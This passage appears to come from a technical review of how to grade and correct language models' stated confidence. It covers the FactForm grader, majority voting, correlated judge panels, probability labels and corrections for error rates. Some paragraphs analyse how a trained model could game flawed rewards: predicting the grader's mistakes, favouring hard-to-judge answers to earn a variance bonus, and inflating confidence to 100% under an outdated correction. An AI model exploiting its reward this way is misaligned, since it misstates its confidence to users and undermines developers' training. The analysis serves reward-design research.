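Researchers have mainly used these methods to score people. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a project that collected forecasts of whether findings from about 3,000 social-science papers would hold up in new studies. Only about 250 such studies were planned, so the project adopted surrogate scoring rules for the forecasts that nobody would check. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) tests surrogate scores and four other ways of rating forecasters without knowing the outcomes. On 14 datasets, averaging the forecasts of the top-rated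 people was more accurate overall than four existing ways of combining everyone's forecasts. The five rating methods did about equally well, so the result does not show that surrogate scoring is better than the other four.

None of these studies corrected the confidence that a language model states. Cai and colleagues come closest, but they measured how many problems their models solved. The mathematics of the correction is the same for a person, a classifier and a language model. However, a language model may never sample the confidence that a corrected score would reward, and it may learn to predict the grader's errors. Researchers could test the correction directly by adding runs with the surrogate score to the experiment proposed earlier, in which they flip a grader's verdicts at known rates.

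## How far does better grading solve the problem?

Correcting a score compensates for a grader's average error rates but leaves its individual mistakes in place. Better grading removes some of those mistakes, including some that a model could learn to predict. For short factual answers, the most accurate grader in the earlier comparison would undo more than half of the hedging on answers that are probably right. It would also slightly inflate confidence in answers that are probably wrong.

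### Checking facts as well as references

Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm to recognise correct answers that the references omit. It works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the question, without the answer, and writes up to three Wikipedia search queries. A program collects about 4,000 characters of text from the results, and the model condenses them into a short factual note or reports that they do not settle the question. Because the model has not seen the answer, it cannot go looking for text that supports it.
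2. The model then reads the question, references, note and answer, and fills in a form with fixed options. The form asks whether the answer commits to one thing, whether it matches a reference, whether the note supports or contradicts it, and whether it says something false about the very thing asked. If neither the references nor the note settle the matter, the model uses its own knowledge.
3. A program turns the form into a score. A reference match gets 1 whatever the note says. Otherwise the note decides, with 1 for support and 0 for contradiction. If the note is silent on an answer that differs from the references, the model's own verdict of correct, unsure or incorrect gives 0.75, 0.5 or 0. A false statement about the thing asked cuts the score to a quarter. The final score is 90% this number and 10% the model's own estimate that the answer is correct.

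For example, the references for a question about the largest city in Ohio list Cleveland, which is out of date. A judge given only the references scores "Columbus" zero, while FactForm gives it full marks because the note supports it.

Feng and colleagues developed FactForm on 624 labelled answers, froze it, and set three criteria for success before drawing the 998 EVOUNA answers used in the earlier comparison. FactForm met all three. Its balanced error, the average of f and n, was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of the eight existing graders, a judge that labels answers correct or incorrect. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.019 to 0.050. A grader's informativeness J is 1 minus twice its balanced error, so J was 0.85 for FactForm and 0.78 for the judge.

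The table applies the formula for m to both graders. Feng and colleagues did not train a model on FactForm's scores, so the values in the table are calculated.

| True chance of being correct | Best existing judge (f = 0.027, n = 0.198) | FactForm (f = 0.073, n = 0.082) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

FactForm rejects far fewer correct answers but accepts more wrong ones. The best confidence to state for an answer with a 95% chance of being correct therefore moves much closer to the true probability, while the best confidence for an answer with a 5% chance moves further from it. The incentive to state informative confidence, which is proportional to J², rises from 60% to 71% of its value under a perfect grader.

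### Where FactForm helps and where it fails

FactForm's improvement comes from answers judged wrong against the references. On answers that EVOUNA's own labels mark incorrect, its balanced error was 0.156, while the language-model judges' was at least 0.316. On answers that those labels mark correct, the best existing judge had a lower error than FactForm, 0.192 against 0.244. Plain matching is therefore hard to improve on when a dataset's references are complete and current, and it takes less compute.

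Giving the factual note to the best existing judge lowered its balanced error to 0.095, mostly because it accepted fewer wrong answers. Its false-negative rate fell only from 0.198 to 0.184, so the best confidence to state for an answer with a 95% chance of being correct would still be about 0.78. FactForm's balanced error rose to 0.092 when the form was removed but the note and rules were kept, and to 0.087 when only the note was removed.

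FactForm can fail in several ways:

- A loosely worded note can support a wrong answer. One note described a gale as covering forces 8 and 9 on the Beaufort scale, and FactForm then accepted "9" where the right answer was 8.
- The form can be too literal. FactForm rejected "New Zealand Cricket" as the team nicknamed the Black Caps because the references name the national cricket team.
- An answer that offers several candidates without choosing one gets a base score of 0.25, although annotators judged 69% of such answers correct. A model trained on these scores could learn to state about 30% confidence whenever it names two possibilities.
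- The advantage depends on the underlying model. When GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek, FactForm's balanced error was 0.071 on the answers that every grader scored, and the three ordinary judges had 0.050 to 0.051. These answers were less contested than average, and the differences were within the margin of error.

The test covered only short factual answers in English and used only Wikipedia as evidence. With two runs of each, FactForm cost about $0.0034 per answer, compared with $0.0008 for an ordinary judge.

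### Asking the same judge again

A simpler idea is to run one judge several times and take the majority verdict. If each vote is wrong 10% of the time and the votes are independent, a majority of three is wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. Lowering both f and n from 10% to 2.8% raises the best confidence for an answer with a 95% chance of being correct from 0.86 to 0.92.

Taking a majority vote over repeated gradings reduces random errors but not mistakes that every vote shares. Suppose a judge always misgrades the same 6% of answers because of bad references, and random errors on the rest bring its total error rate to 10%. Three votes lower the total to 6.5%, and no number of votes can bring it below 6%.

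Voting can also make an error more consistent. If a judge accepts a correct answer in 40% of runs, a majority vote over many runs will almost always reject it, just as large majorities nearly always chose "seven" in the continents example. Averaging the votes keeps the label at 0.40 on average, so it is safer than taking the majority when the judge is wrong in more than half of its runs.

Repeated grading helps somewhat. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that the majority of three runs was more accurate than a typical single run. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that the gain is limited because errors in repeated votes are correlated. They tested Qwen and MiniMax judges on LLMBar, a benchmark that asks which of two responses follows instructions better. The correlation between the errors in different votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen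 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges, where 0 means independence. Predictions that assumed independence typically missed the actual accuracy of the combined votes by 8 points, while predictions that allowed for the correlation missed it by less than 1.

Agreement between a judge's runs is weak evidence that its verdict is right. When Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues had the judge vote five times on each student answer, the votes were unanimous for 89.5% of answers, but the majority verdict was right only about three quarters of the time. At least about 15% of the unanimous verdicts must therefore have been wrong. The share of votes for the winning verdict was also a worse estimate of the judge's accuracy (ECE 0.229) than the confidence the judge stated in a single run (0.166).

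### Panels of different judges

Judges from different companies might be expected to make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human labels per item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula for k judges with average correlation r gives the equivalent number of independent judges:

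k/(1 + (k − 1)r) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

On 1,000 items from one collection, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other collections, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. These comparisons slightly overstate the best judge's accuracy, because Kohli used the same labels to identify that judge. Some of the shared "errors" may also be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. However, the panel was again equivalent to about two independent judges when it compared chatbot responses.

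More accurate judges do not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. The models averaged 92% accuracy, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time.

A panel's votes can also give a probability instead of a majority verdict. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those. Someone who had measured this on labelled examples could label a unanimous verdict 0.91 instead of 1. Li (2026) develops this approach in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, weighting each judge by its record on labelled examples, combining the votes into one score, and fitting a curve that turns the score into a probability.

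If we know exactly how the votes relate to the truth, adding a judge can't make the best probability estimate worse on average, because we can ignore the new vote. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, since we can reverse its votes. In practice, labelled examples are limited, so Li compared full panels of 38 to 174 judges with panels of only the most accurate ones. On all four benchmarks, the calibrated full panel had a lower log loss (the log score with its sign reversed) than the five most accurate judges. On RewardBench 2, for example, the full panel's loss was 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the top five.

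The size of these gains is doubtful. On JudgeBench, another of the benchmarks, the full panel chose the right response in 74% of pairs before calibration. After calibration, its log loss was 0.016, which corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the right response. Fitting a curve to a single score cannot add that much information unless the score already separated right responses from wrong ones almost perfectly. The argument for keeping weak judges is sound, but these numbers are not good evidence of how much those judges help.

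### Answers the judge cannot decide

Many judges can decline to give a verdict. Discarding the answers they decline to judge biases the labels if those answers are right more or less often than the rest. For four earlier graders that Feng and colleagues examined, 79% to 89% of the answers marked "cannot judge" were correct. Each grader marked only 9 to 28 answers this way, so the percentages are rough.

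Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right. The judge grades 900 of the answers perfectly and cannot decide on the other 100, of which 85 are right. The table shows the resulting average label, which is also the average of the confidences that earn the most reward.

| Treatment of the 100 undecided answers | Average label |
|---|---|
| Discard them | 57% |
| Mark them wrong | 52% |
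| Give each a label of 0.5 | 57% |
| Give each a label of 0.85 | 60% |

Only the last treatment gives the true average of 60%. If the model had been right on 95% of the other answers, discarding the same 100 would have raised the average label instead of lowering it.

The bias can be much larger for particular kinds of answers, because judges do not decline at random. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) evaluated an AI dental-hygiene coach and found that missing scores clustered in particular judges and questions, and for one judge in longer prompts. When the researchers reran the judges they hosted themselves, the same scores were missing. How often a judge declines also varies widely. GPT-6.1 Terra declined to score 8% to 13% of answers under Feng and colleagues' ordinary judging prompts but 0.1% under FactForm, where even "unsure" leads to a score.

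### Using a probability as the label

A judge can also give each answer a score z between 0 and 1, and training can compare the stated confidence q with that score. For answers that the model cannot tell apart, the average squared error is

E[(q − z)²] = (q − z̄)² + Var(z),

where z̄ is the judge's average score for those answers. Only the first term depends on q, so the best confidence is z̄. If the judge is calibrated on these answers, its average score must equal the share of them that are right, so z̄ = p and the best confidence is the true chance. The log score has the same optimum because its expected value also depends only on the average label.

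The proof requires the judge to be calibrated on each kind of answer the model can distinguish, not just overall. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half have a 50% chance. A judge that gives every answer 0.7 is calibrated overall, but a model trained on its scores does best by stating 0.7 every time. The weather-forecasting method that replaced each verdict with a probability based on average accuracy brought back most of the hedging for the same reason.

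When the condition holds, probability labels are less noisy than accurate labels of 0 and 1. For example, if answers have a 70% chance of being right, and a calibrated judge scores two thirds of them 0.9 and the rest 0.3, the judge's labels have a variance of 0.08, compared with 0.21 for accurate right-or-wrong labels. A model can therefore learn from fewer of them.

Probability labels cause a problem if a developer simply puts them into the RLCR reward that Damani and colleagues introduced. A line of algebra, which is an original derivation, gives

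z − (q − z)² = q(2z − q) + z(1 − z).

The last term is a bonus that is largest when the judge's score is 0.5 and zero when the score is 0 or 1. With a calibrated judge, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.50 on average if the judge always scores it 0.5. An answer with a 70% chance earns only 0.49 on average if the judge always correctly scores it 0 or 1. The model would then do best by giving answers that are hard to judge. Using q(2z − q) as the reward, the same form as in the corrected version of RLCR, removes the bonus.

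### Training with a calibrated judge

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used probability labels to train a model's answers, but not its stated confidence. The labels came from a judge built by their employer, FuturixAI. The judge is a 26-billion-parameter language model with an added output layer that returns probabilities for fixed options instead of text. It is given a mathematics problem and a response, but no reference answer, and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor asked the judge each question with the two options in both orders, averaged the results, and adjusted them by Platt scaling on 1,024 labelled answers from other models.

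They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 problems for 100 steps, changing only the reward.

| Reward | Problems solved on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge built on the same model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge worked as well as the answer key on this test. Its ECE on the answers produced during training was 0.074, about half the 0.141 of the ordinary judge, whose probabilities come from the model's next word. But the 1.3-point difference in problems solved between the two judges was within the margin of error. This fits the earlier finding that the exact values of the labels affect accuracy less than they affect stated confidence.

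The judge's scores were 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy on average, so a model trained to match them would be slightly underconfident. On 1,758 problems that the model usually failed, the scores were too high by a larger margin, averaging 28% when only 17% of the answers were right. A model that matched those scores would be overconfident on these problems.

Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to the mixed difficulty of the labelled answers used for calibration. They suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, but did not test this. A similar step on programming tasks lowered the judge's ECE from 0.142 to 0.090. They used one model, one subject and one run for each reward.

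Probabilities also let a developer accept a judge's confident verdicts and send the uncertain ones to a second judge. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with Jev and Decider, two judges of the same general type as FuturixAI's. Even with cutoffs chosen using the human labels, the combination was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. Confident mistakes are the main obstacle, because they are never sent to the second judge, which would usually repeat them anyway. On Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the language-model judges' verdicts matched Jev's, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent.

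### Better grading or correction?

Better grading costs money for every answer, while correction takes human time at the start. Agnihotri and Kapoor's training run produced 25,600 answers, eight for each question drawn. At Feng and colleagues' prices, grading that many short factual answers would cost about $58 with FactForm, which can reuse its note for all eight answers, and about $20 with an ordinary judge. Correction adds almost no cost per answer, but someone has to check answers by hand to measure f and n. The annotators in the FactForm test reported spending about 1.4 minutes on each answer, so checking 1,000 answers would take one person about 23 hours. A developer would also need some hand-checked answers to test whether a new grader is better.

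Automatic judges cannot replace most of this checking. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that, if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* how to use those labels well to estimate a model's average accuracy. Their preferred methods measure the gap between the judge and human annotators on a small sample, then use it to adjust the judge's average over a large one. These methods give more precise estimates than the usual formula, which divides by J, but they correct only the average, not the label for each answer.

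Correcting for average error rates removes the bias from errors that the model cannot predict, but not from those it can predict from the question or wording. Better grading can fix these predictable errors one cause at a time. Accepting more answer formats helps when a mathematics checker rejects equivalent expressions, and outside evidence helps when references are incomplete. Neither remedy removes a mistake that appears in the references, the evidence and the human annotators' judgments alike.

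The two remedies work well together because a better grader makes the corrected labels less noisy. For an answer with a 95% chance of being right, the corrected label's variance is 0.30 with the best existing judge in Feng and colleagues' test and at most 0.15 with FactForm. Training on corrected FactForm scores would therefore need about half as many answers to reach the same precision.

Developers should improve the grader before correcting for its errors, because the old error rates no longer apply once the grader changes. Suppose a developer switches from that judge to FactForm but keeps correcting with the judge's rates. Answers with a 95% chance of being right get an average score of 0.876 from FactForm, and the outdated correction turns this into (0.876 − 0.027)/0.775 = 1.10, which is capped at 1. The model would then earn the most reward by stating 100% confidence in every answer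 with at least an 86% chance of being right.
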